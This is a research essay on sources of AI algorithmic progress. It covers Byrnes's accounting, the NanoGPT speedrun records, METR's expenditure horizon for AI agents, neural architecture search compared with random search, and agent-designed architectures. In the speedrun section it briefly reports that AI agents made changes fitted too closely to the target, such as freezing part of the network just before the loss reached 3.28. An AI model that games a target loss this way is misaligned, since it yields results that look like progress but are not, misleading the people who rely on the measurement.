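Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to account for progress by listing the innovations since the transformer. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, have contributed less than 10× since 2018. His guess includes 2–3× for mixtures of experts, under 1.5× for the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and about 2× for everything they left out. He puts methods for handling long texts in a separate category, which he considers important but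 cannot quantify.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open-source language model that matches GPT-2 on DCLM's 22 tasks. Its developer, Andrej Karpathy, reports that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a reduction of about 600×. Byrnes suggests dividing this reduction as follows.

| Cause | Guessed gain | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
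| Learning algorithm, including architecture | 5× | 25% |
| Fitting the program to the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |
| Total | 600× | 100% |

Byrnes's figures of 8× for data and 5× for the learning algorithm are closer together than Patel and Han's 12× and 3.7×, but both attribute more to data. This agreement is weak evidence, because Byrnes chose his figures to show that his account could explain the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. Nobody has retrained nanochat on GPT-2's data to check his figures.

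One reader objected that the inventory omits more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models, including the Muon optimizer, which alone might be worth 2×. The reader also pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of their compute, although the Gopher paper described no obvious algorithmic advantage. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times more text from books. The models differed in both data and unpublished training methods, so either could explain the gap.

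Another reader questioned whether one can separate data from algorithms at all. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems needs both a collection of problems and a method for learning from them, and each is worth little without the other. Patel and Han avoided this difficulty by studying only pretraining. They also left out synthetic and expert-written data, so their experiment supports Millidge's claim about web text but does not test it for the data that laboratories now pay most for.

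In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives another reason to think such data matters. Capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than architectures that work best at large scale. But he notes that some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic or distilled data and still found very fast progress.

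### Old architectures with new training in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have separated architecture from training recipe more directly, by training an old network with a modern recipe. Their standard measure is the share of ImageNet photographs that a network classifies correctly on its first guess.

*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) started with a 200-layer version of ResNet, a convolutional network from 2015. The network reached 79.0% accuracy with its original training recipe. Longer training, stronger regularization and other recipe changes raised this to 82.2%, and two small architecture changes then raised it to 83.4%. The recipe therefore contributed 3.2 of the 4.4 points. When their sizes were also chosen better, the updated networks matched the accuracy of EfficientNet, a product of architecture search, and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times faster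 on Google's chips.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised the accuracy of the 50-layer ResNet from about 76% to 80.4% by updating the training recipe, without changing the architecture or using extra data. Researchers who compared the old network trained with its original recipe to a new network trained with a modern one would have credited this gain to the new architecture.

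Neither result is purely an efficiency gain. The best recipe in *ResNet strikes back* uses 600 passes through the data, compared with about 90 in the usual older recipe, so it needs more than six times as much compute. The two studies show that the training recipe can raise the accuracy of a fixed architecture, but they do not give a compute-equivalent gain.

Later work attributed more of the gain to architecture. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), Liu, Mao and colleagues raised the same 50-layer network's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% with a modern training recipe. They then redesigned the network step by step, borrowing ideas from vision transformers while keeping the number of operations similar, and reached 82.0%. Architecture contributed 3.2 of the 5.9 points gained. The redesigned convolutional network slightly outperformed a comparable vision transformer, which scored 81.3%.

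The similarity between the two types of network also holds with far more compute. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. After further training on ImageNet, the best network reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as published results for vision transformers trained with similar compute. The researchers did not retrain the transformers themselves. Their convolutional design was recent, so the result does not show that the original ResNet would have matched the transformers.

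In image classification, much of the apparent advantage of a new architecture disappeared when the older type received equal training and some redesign. The same might be true of some refinements to language models. But the LSTM's disadvantage grew with compute even with a tuned recipe, which suggests that the architecture itself mattered.

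## Public speed contests: the NanoGPT record

Since May 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model in the shortest time. Keller Jordan started the contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, and keeps its rules and results in a public repository, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024). Contestants use eight H100 chips and text from FineWeb, a dataset of web pages. A run ends when the model's loss on held-out FineWeb text falls to 3.28. Andrej Karpathy had reached that loss in 45 minutes with a replica of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

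Contestants may change the architecture, the training recipe and the code, but not the chips, the text or the tokenizer. Each record builds on the previous record's code, so dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup from the latest change. That speedup depends on the order in which the changes were made.

Loss varies slightly between runs, so contestants must submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target. Jordan waives this rule for changes that affect only the speed of the software. At least two, and probably four, of the records set under the waiver in 2025 narrowly missed the target, with a loss of 3.281. Jordan let them stand because he thought an earlier change of his own had caused the error.

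### What made training faster

In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI coding agent to help classify the 77 records set as of March. By then, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

| Origin of the idea | Gain | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
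| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | 14% |

Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimizer, compared with a third of the later records. METR also rated how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adapting a known technique, produced a speedup of about 21×, out of 31× in total. If the gains multiply, deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of 1.5.

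The early records came mainly from changes to the architecture. Attention and parallelization then became more important. More recently, contestants have worked more on the optimizer and on kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a chip.

METR describes this shift without giving a total for each category. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) assigns a category to each of the first 21 records, which cut the time to 2.93 minutes. Multiplying the speedups in each category gives the gains below.

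| Category | Gain | Share (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2.3× | 31% |
| Embeddings, including position encoding | 1.9× | 23% |
| Attention | 1.6× | 18% |
| Optimizer | 1.4× | 13% |
| Parallelization, number formats and software updates | 1.4× | 13% |
| Other tuning | 1.1× | 3% |

Embeddings and attention are also parts of a network's architecture, and counting them would raise architecture's share to 72%. But the largest embedding record also tuned the learning rate, and the largest attention record relied on FlexAttention, a new software library. Without those two records, the share is 45%.

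On a log scale, the first 21 records account for 79% of the full 31× speedup. Architecture's share of the full speedup could be from 24% to 77%, depending on how much it contributed to later records. The contest is therefore evidence that architecture played a substantial role, but it doesn't establish a precise figure.

Most of the early speedup came from learning more from each token. A February 2025 copy of the repository, Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists a training time of 3 minutes on 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 45 minutes on 10 billion tokens for the baseline. Training was 15 times faster on 13.7 times fewer tokens, so the time per token fell by a factor of only about 1.1. Systems engineering had less room to speed up training because Karpathy's code was already well optimized.

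The log includes only ideas that worked, so it cannot show how often a new architecture fails. One contributor told METR that he tried about 30 ideas over three days before finding a form of attention that cut the time by 3.1%. Another record, which cut the time by 0.7%, took about 20 hours of exploration, mostly on failed ideas.

### Muon and the move to larger models

Muon, the contest's best-known contribution to large models, is an optimizer and so part of the training recipe. An optimizer's correction to a grid of weights is usually large in a few directions and small in the rest. Muon makes the sizes roughly equal so that the network also learns in the rarer directions, as *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) explains. It does this by replacing the correction matrix USVᵀ with approximately UVᵀ, using about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

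Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a 1.26× gain. Developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, according to *Turbo-Muon* (2025). *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) and a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), both cite earlier work to report that Muon needs about half as much compute as AdamW. The AliceAI report adds that each Muon step needs extra computation and communication between chips.

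The contest's other improvements also transferred fairly well to somewhat larger models. In January 2025, Jordan scaled up the record code for a second track with a 350-million-parameter baseline and a lower target loss. Training time fell from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a 12× speedup, compared with 15× on the small track at the time. He had earlier scaled up the October 2024 code to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense. Training cost fell from $576 for Karpathy's version to $233, a 2.5× saving, compared with at least 3.4× on the small track at the time.

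These models are tiny by current standards. By the 6ND rule, a run with 0.73 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 took more than six million times as much. Jordan doubts that some of the changes will scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores. Because the contest has one target loss and one small scale, it also cannot reveal gains that grow with compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does.

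### The yearly rate and the cost of GPT-2

A 31× speedup in 22 months is 6.5× a year, but much of it was catching up. Karpathy's replica had a largely 2019 design, so the early gains were ones that other researchers had already published. Over the seven years since GPT-2, a 31× speedup is 1.6× a year. In the roughly 15 months after record 19, set in January 2025, training time fell by 57%, a speedup of roughly 2× a year.

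METR reports that Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach, in separate analyses of progress since 2019, both found FLOP efficiency improving by about 1.6–1.7× a year. Their overall estimates differ widely. Whitfill estimates a 707× speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from smaller number formats and FlashAttention. Gundlach estimates a 75× reduction in cost, which also depends on hardware prices.

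At 1.6–1.7× a year, FLOP efficiency would improve by 27–41× in seven years. Dividing Whitfill's total by this leaves about 17–26× for running the operations faster, which is close to the highest estimate for systems engineering. Most of that speedup would have come before the contest began.

The 600× fall in cost from GPT-2 to Karpathy's nanochat took seven years, an average of about 2.5× a year. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy says many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.

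Part of this saving comes from cheaper hardware. OpenAI's run used 32 Google TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each, and nanochat's used eight H100s at about $3 an hour each. A TPU v3 device has a peak speed of about 420 trillion operations per second and an H100 about 990 trillion, so at peak speed a dollar bought 6.3 times as many operations on the H100s.

| Cause | Gain | Gain per year | Share (log scale) |
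|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper operations | 6.3× | 1.3× | 29% |
| Software, including algorithms, data and utilization | 94× | 1.9× | 71% |
| Total | 590× | 2.5× | 100% |

The hardware factor is close to the 6× that Byrnes guessed. Using the highest speed Nvidia advertises for the H100 would roughly double it, but that speed requires half the weights in a matrix to be zero, which is unusual in training. The 94× includes gains from nanochat's better data and newer training recipe, so it doesn't measure architecture alone.

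### AI agents as contestants

Zhao, Magka and colleagues also used the contest's early records to test whether AI agents can do this kind of work. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the code for one record and tried to match the next. For example, if the next record had cut the time from 12 minutes to 10 and the agent got it down to 11, it recovered 50% of the speedup.

Without hints, none of the four models, all from early 2025 or before, recovered more than 20% of an improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 46%, when given pseudocode, a written description and a short paper explaining the change. When o3-mini had to build on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

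By early 2026, the official list credited AI agents with four records, each shared with a person. The agents improved communication between chips, wrote faster kernels and changed the training schedule. One of them, Station, discovered that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records were often similar. The developers did not disclose how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.

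Contestants in a separate track keep the architecture fixed and try to reach the target in fewer training steps by changing the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on this track by agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

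The agents were good at tuning and at combining published methods, many of them from other contestants. In a version of the experiment where every idea had to be new, they could not improve on the baseline. The company's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. These results show that agents can search effectively for a better training recipe, but the experiment did not test whether agents can design architectures. Karpathy's autoresearch project, which has an agent improve nanochat's training code, is a closer test.

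### The budget at which people become cheaper

In July 2026, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then slow down, so they are better value than people below this budget and worse value above it.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

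METR then let six models work on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, with budgets of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, cut training time by about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two human contributions.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

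| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison probably favors people, because the human figure leaves out the cost of chips and unpaid background work, while running experiments made up 70–90% of the agents' costs. METR thinks a more efficient setup would not change the horizons dramatically. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which may have left fewer easy gains to find.

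The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest came from changes fitted too closely to the target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Human contributors more often changed the architecture or the system in ways that could apply elsewhere.

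METR had also tried starting the agents from record 12, but they seemed to remember later records from their training data. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, wrote "Let me apply known speedrun improvements" and then named one. METR left those runs out of its results. When asked, none of the models showed knowledge of the records after 78, although they could still have learned relevant ideas from published papers.

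## Architecture search experiments and the random-search test

The agents in the speed contest mostly tuned designs that people had already chosen. Researchers had used architecture search to automate that choice for years before those agents existed. Early searches found networks that rivalled hand-made ones, but it was unclear how much the search method had contributed. One test is to pick candidates at random from the same search space and compare the results.

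### Four search methods

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small LSTM, called the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters and the connections to earlier layers. A program then built the network, trained it and measured its accuracy on validation images, which are held back from training. Zoph and Le used a reinforcement learning rule called REINFORCE to update the controller's weights, θ:

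change in θ ∝ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ)

Here R is a reward based on accuracy, b is a moving average of earlier results, and aₜ is the controller's t-th choice. If recent networks averaged a reward of 0.80 and the next one gets 0.85, the update makes all the choices in that network more likely, whereas a reward of 0.75 would make them less likely. It is impossible to tell from one network's reward which of its choices helped, so the method needs thousands of networks.

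*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution, which does not need a controller. The search started with a population of 100 random networks. In each round, the program drew 25 networks from the population, copied the most accurate one, usually changed one operation or connection at random, and trained the copy. It then added the copy to the population and removed the oldest network. A network that did well by luck was therefore soon removed, and its design survived only if its copies also trained well.

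Both methods train every candidate from scratch and then discard its weights. Pham, Guan and colleagues avoided this in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) with a method called ENAS. They built one large network that contained every candidate as a part, so two candidates with the same operation in the same place used the same weights. Their program alternated between training these shared weights and training a controller to choose good candidates. At the end, it retrained only the best candidate from scratch.

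*DARTS* (2018) replaced the choice among operations with a weighted mixture that gradient descent can adjust. At each connection, the network applies all the candidate operations to its input x and adds up the results:

mixed output = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)

The numbers α describe the architecture. If three operations start with equal values of α, each contributes a third of the output. If the search ends with contributions of 60%, 30% and 10%, the final network keeps only the first operation. The search solves a two-level problem:

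minimize L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, α)

The inner level finds the best ordinary weights, w, for a given architecture on the training data. The outer level finds the architecture whose trained weights give the lowest loss on validation data. Using separate data for the outer level makes the search less likely to favor operations that only help the network memorize its training examples.

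Solving the inner problem exactly would mean retraining the network after every small change to α. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains that DARTS instead takes a single training step, alternating between updates to w and α. The "second-order" version of DARTS accounts for how a change in α would alter that training step, while the "first-order" version leaves this out and uses less compute.

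### What the first searches cost and gained

Most early searches used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives test errors with and without CutOut, a training technique that hides part of each image. It combines figures from Pham and colleagues, Real and colleagues, and a later comparison of search methods by Li and Talwalkar.

| Network | Search method | GPU-days of search | Error | Error with CutOut |
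|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | None (designed by people) | – | 3.46% | 2.56% |
| Zoph and Le's best | Controller | 16,800–22,400 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | Controller, smaller space | 1,350–1,800 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | about 3,150 | 3.34% | – |
| ENAS | Controller, shared weights | about 0.5 | 3.54% | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 5 | – | 2.76% |

The first figure is uncertain. Pham and colleagues report that Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for 21 to 28 days, but the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* gives two weeks, which would be 11,200 GPU-days. The studies also used different GPUs.

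Even this search did not clearly beat human-designed networks. After training 12,800 candidates, it produced a network with an error rate of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to each layer. That was slightly better than one version of DenseNet (3.74%) but worse than another (3.46%).

The later searches found networks that were about as accurate as DenseNet but had far fewer parameters. NASNet-A had 3.3 million, compared with about 26 million for DenseNet. The training recipe affected accuracy more than the choice among searched networks did. CutOut lowered NASNet-A's error by 0.76 percentage points, while the searched networks trained without it differed by at most 0.31 points.

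The gain was clearer on ImageNet. Real and colleagues enlarged the network they had found on CIFAR-10 and retrained it, reaching 82.8% accuracy with 23.1 billion multiply-add operations per image. The best hand-designed network in their comparison reached 81.5% with 32.0 billion. The searched network was 1.3 points more accurate with 28% fewer operations, though the training recipes were not identical. A larger version of the searched network reached 83.9%.

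In language modeling, the early gain did not last. Zoph and Le searched for a new recurrent cell, the unit that updates a recurrent network's summary of the text. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, their cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best network. But Pham and colleagues' table includes an LSTM, an existing hand-made design, that reached 57.3 with a better training recipe and less than half as many parameters. The table has no result for Zoph and Le's cell with the newer recipe, so it does not show which architecture was better.

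### Random search as a control

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one architecture and uses it, from random search, which draws many, evaluates them and keeps the best. Random sampling tests the search space, while random search also benefits from evaluating candidates.

Early papers often used weak controls. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with one randomly sampled architecture from each search space. The random recurrent cell had a perplexity of 81.2, compared with 55.8 for the cell that ENAS found. This shows that a single random architecture can perform badly, but not that searching with a controller is better than sampling several hundred architectures at random.

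Real and colleagues used a stronger control, running evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each with the same code and 20,000 candidates per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search. Evolution improved faster at first and found networks that needed fewer operations than those reinforcement learning found.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked whether random search could compete if it also had an efficient way to evaluate candidates. They tested two versions of random search, using the same search spaces as DARTS and similar amounts of compute.

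One version used early stopping. It trained each random candidate briefly, kept the best quarter and trained those four times longer, then repeated the selection. It tried more than 300 architectures on Penn Treebank and more than 700 on CIFAR-10. The other used weight sharing. It trained one large network by activating a random architecture at each step, then used the shared weights to compare thousands of random candidates.

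| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Average error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random search (8 or 24 candidates) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, second-order | 55.7 | 2.76% |
| Hand-made network | 54.4 | 2.56% |

The hand-designed network for CIFAR-10 had at least six times as many parameters as the others, but the one for Penn Treebank, an LSTM with a modified output layer, was about the same size as the searched networks.

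On CIFAR-10, DARTS improved on the earlier random search by 0.53 percentage points. Random search with weight sharing achieved 0.44 points of that without any method for choosing better candidates. On Penn Treebank, random search with weight sharing slightly outperformed DARTS. Most of the apparent benefit of gradient-based search therefore came from testing more candidates, using less compute for each. Li and Talwalkar estimate that evaluating one architecture on Penn Treebank took half a GPU-day with full training, nine minutes with early stopping and 0.2 minutes with weight sharing.

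Repeated runs weaken the claim that random search was as good as DARTS. A second run of random search on Penn Treebank gave a perplexity of 56.5, one point worse than the first, while Li and Talwalkar's rerun of DARTS got 55.9. Over six runs on CIFAR-10, random search averaged an error of 2.92%, and their rerun of DARTS averaged 2.78%. Li and Talwalkar also tuned random search until its results were competitive, though they used final training settings that others had chosen for DARTS. The evidence suggests that DARTS's gradient-based search had a small advantage on CIFAR-10 and leaves the result on Penn Treebank uncertain.

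Li and Talwalkar found other reasons to be cautious about small differences. They reviewed 12 papers from major conferences and could not exactly reproduce any of them, because none supplied all the necessary code, settings and random seeds. In their rerun of DARTS on CIFAR-10, the best of four architectures after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600.

Weight sharing can also distort the comparison of candidates. According to *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019), it prevents any one architecture from reaching its best performance, because the weights must also serve the others. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) found that several leading methods did about as well on average as random choice from the same search spaces, and that weight sharing often ranked candidates wrongly. A search method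 that relies on such rankings has little useful information to learn from.

*NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) extended this test to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method, the researchers measured how much the architecture it found improved on the average of architectures sampled at random from the same space and trained with the same recipe. This removes any advantage a method gets from a well-designed space or a better recipe. Many methods struggled to beat the random average by a significant margin. In further tests on the DARTS search space, the training recipe affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture did.

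### Why random candidates do well

Random search works when good architectures are common. If it draws n candidates, the chance that at least one is in the best fraction p of the search space is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 500 draws, the chance of drawing at least one from the best 1% is 99.3%. If the best 1% all perform about equally well, a more sophisticated search method can gain very little.

Most early search spaces contained many good candidates because people had built known good ideas into them. In the space that Real and colleagues used, people had fixed the overall structure of the network, the connections between its blocks, and the number of blocks and filters. The search chose only what went inside two types of block, from a short list of operations already common in hand-made networks.

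Benchmarks with precomputed results show that the search may add little. For NAS-Bench-201, researchers trained every architecture in a small search space and published the results, so the best possible outcome is known. The table gives test accuracies from a comparison in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The last dataset is a version of ImageNet with tiny images and 120 classes.

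| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, designed by people | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% |
| Random search, 500 candidates | 93.70% | 71.04% | 44.57% |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 candidates | 93.85% | 71.71% | 45.24% |
| Evolution, 500 candidates | 93.92% | 71.84% | 45.54% |
| Original DARTS | 54.30% | 15.61% | 16.32% |
| Λ-DARTS | 94.36% | 73.51% | 46.34% |
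| Best in the search space | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% |

On each dataset, evolution closed about a third of the gap between random search and the best architecture. The differences were smaller than or similar to the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the hand-made ResNet did slightly better than the average result of all three searches with 500 candidates.

The original DARTS failed badly on this benchmark even though it had done well in its own search space. Later versions, such as *Λ-DARTS* (2022), largely fixed the problem and came close to the best possible result. This is good evidence that gradient-based search can work, but researchers developed those versions after the benchmark's results were public, so their success may not carry over to a space where the best architecture is unknown.

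Results on an earlier benchmark, NAS-Bench-101, are more favorable to search. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 trained networks reached 93.66% accuracy on average, while the best network in the space reached 94.18%, which it describes as a large gap. A perfect search would have removed about 8% of the errors left by random search, which is useful in a competitive field but small compared with the effect of a better training recipe.

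The random-search results show that the people who chose the operations and overall structure had already made many of the decisions that mattered. If every candidate in a space contains the same good ideas, random sampling will find a network that benefits from them. Comparing search methods within that space will not measure the value of those ideas, so the results do not show that architecture is unimportant.

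### Searches in wider spaces

Search methods can help more when good candidates are rare. Real and colleagues ran smaller experiments in three search spaces of increasing size and found that evolution's advantage over reinforcement learning was clearest in the largest space.

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) went much further in *AutoML-Zero*, searching over short programs made of basic mathematical operations, with no neural network layers supplied. The evolutionary search had to find both a way to make predictions and a way to learn from examples. Starting from empty programs, it rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several known techniques for improving them.

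Acceptable programs in this space could be as rare as one in 10¹², even for simple tasks. At that rate, a random search of 20,000 programs would have about a 1 in 50 million chance of finding one. Evolution did better because it could build on partly successful programs, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder.

*AutoML-Zero* is strong evidence that a search method can matter, but it found things that were already known, and its small tasks were very different from training a large language model. A wider search space contains more possible inventions but also many more useless candidates, and testing one large language model can cost millions of dollars.

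Search can also save compute without finding a better final network. Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search method by how much more compute random search would need to match it, which is similar to a compute-equivalent gain. *CARL* (2025) trains a program to predict the accuracy of untested architectures. On NAS-Bench-201, it needed results for only 80 architectures, about a sixth as many as random search or evolution. Testing fewer architectures saves compute, but the search still cannot find one better than the best in the search space.

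To exceed that limit, researchers have to change the search space. Yoshimura and colleagues let their search assemble networks from parts of existing source code. It improved on earlier methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10, although some of those methods had already matched the best network in NAS-Bench-201. The gain from changing the space was about as large as the gap between random search and that network.

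The 2023 survey found that random search does surprisingly well in standard search spaces, but not in large and varied ones. Researchers still use evolutionary search. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses Real and colleagues' evolutionary algorithm by default, but has a language model design the search space.

### Searched designs that changed practice

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) was one of the most influential image networks to come from a search. Tan and Le searched for a small network with high accuracy and few operations, then enlarged it with a simple rule. Each step multiplied the depth by about 1.2, the width by 1.1 and the image resolution by 1.15, which roughly doubled the number of operations. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet, matching an enlarged AmoebaNet with 8.4 times fewer parameters.

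Only EfficientNet's small starting network came from architecture search. People devised the scaling rule, and the main building block came from an earlier hand-designed network. Retrained ResNets later matched EfficientNet's accuracy and trained faster, so EfficientNet's low operation count did not always save time.

The best-known language architecture found by search had less lasting influence. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started its evolutionary search from the ordinary transformer instead of random networks. The search trained promising candidates longer and stopped the others early. The resulting architecture matched the quality of a large transformer on English-to-German translation while using 37.6% fewer parameters.

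The Evolved Transformer lost that advantage in Tay and colleagues' larger language models, where it did worse than the ordinary Transformer. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 do not use its layout. The search had optimized a translation model at modest scale, so its result was a poor guide to what would work in much larger models trained on general text.

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for better language models directly. Its search also started from a transformer but could change the basic operations inside each layer. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes. One squares the output of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a small convolution after the projections that produce attention's inputs, so each position also uses information from its neighbors.

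The paper reports a fourfold reduction in training compute compared with the T5 architecture for a model with 500 million parameters. This is larger than the combined gain of 1.33× to 2.7× that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four other refinements, but the baselines and experiments differ. Developers have generally adopted parts of Primer instead of the whole design. Nvidia used squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models, and NanoGPT contestants use it too. Small convolutions are common in newer alternatives to attention, although researchers also developed them independently of Primer.

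Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, used automated search to find Swish, a function that may have spread more widely than any of these networks. Swish is part of SwiGLU, the activation in Llama and many other language models. But other researchers had already proposed the same function under another name, and people designed the gate that SwiGLU adds to it. The 1.17× gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for SwiGLU therefore cannot be credited entirely to search.

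### Faster language models

Recent architecture searches for language models often aim to reduce the computing resources a trained model needs to run. *Puzzle* (Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues, 2024) trains more efficient replacements for each layer to imitate the original, then chooses the combination that best preserves quality within limits on speed and memory. Nvidia used it to reduce a Llama model from 70 billion parameters to 51 billion. The new model produced text 2.17 times faster and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy.

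Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a related method, PostNAS, to develop Nvidia's *Jet-Nemotron*. They started with a trained transformer and froze the weights of the layers between its attention operations. They then searched for where full attention mattered most and replaced it elsewhere with linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of storing information about every earlier token. They also compared types of linear attention, designed a new one and adjusted its dimensions for speed on real hardware.

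This greatly reduces memory use for long texts. In a model with 28 layers, keeping full attention in only two would cut the memory that grows with text length by a factor of 14. A chip could then process many more texts at once. Gu and colleagues report that their two-billion-parameter model generated text up to 53.6 times faster than a comparable Qwen3 model at a length of 256,000 tokens, and read the input up to 6.1 times faster.

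The 53.6-fold gain was in speed, not capability or training efficiency, and it depends on text length and hardware. The model's accuracy was similar to or better than that of several other small models, but the models' training data also differed. The search also began with a model that another developer had already paid to train.

Faster generation can still improve capability indirectly, because a developer could let the model reason for longer at the same cost or generate more attempts during reinforcement learning. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to compare the original model with the one found by the search at equal total cost, including the search and the compute used to answer questions.

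## AI agents that design architectures

Most of the searches described so far were limited to options that people had listed, such as a set of operations for each layer. A language model can instead write each candidate architecture as code, so it can propose operations that nobody listed in advance. It can also use ideas from papers in its training data or papers it looks up during the search.

This freedom makes failure more likely. The code may crash, or it may run but let the network see the tokens it is supposed to predict, which makes its loss misleadingly low. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ASI-ARCH, the paper's system for designing architectures, with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose program that evolves code. Both used the same language model and had 120 attempts. About 37% of ASI-ARCH's attempts produced a usable result,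 compared with 8% of OpenEvolve's.

Language models may also propose variations on familiar designs. Yoshimura and colleagues try to avoid this by having an algorithm choose what kind of change to make and where, while the language model only fills in the details. Some of their prompts tell the model to depart from its usual choices. They report that relying less on the language model can produce better architectures, though they tested this only on image classification.

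### How ASI-ARCH works

ASI-ARCH searches for better forms of linear attention, the memory-saving kind of attention used in Jet-Nemotron. It starts from DeltaNet, a design that corrects its fixed-size summary of the text as it processes each new token.

In each round, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and three notes from a knowledge base that researchers compiled from about 100 papers on linear attention. The model writes code for a new layer and explains the idea behind it. Automated checks reject proposals that closely resemble earlier ones or contain obvious errors.

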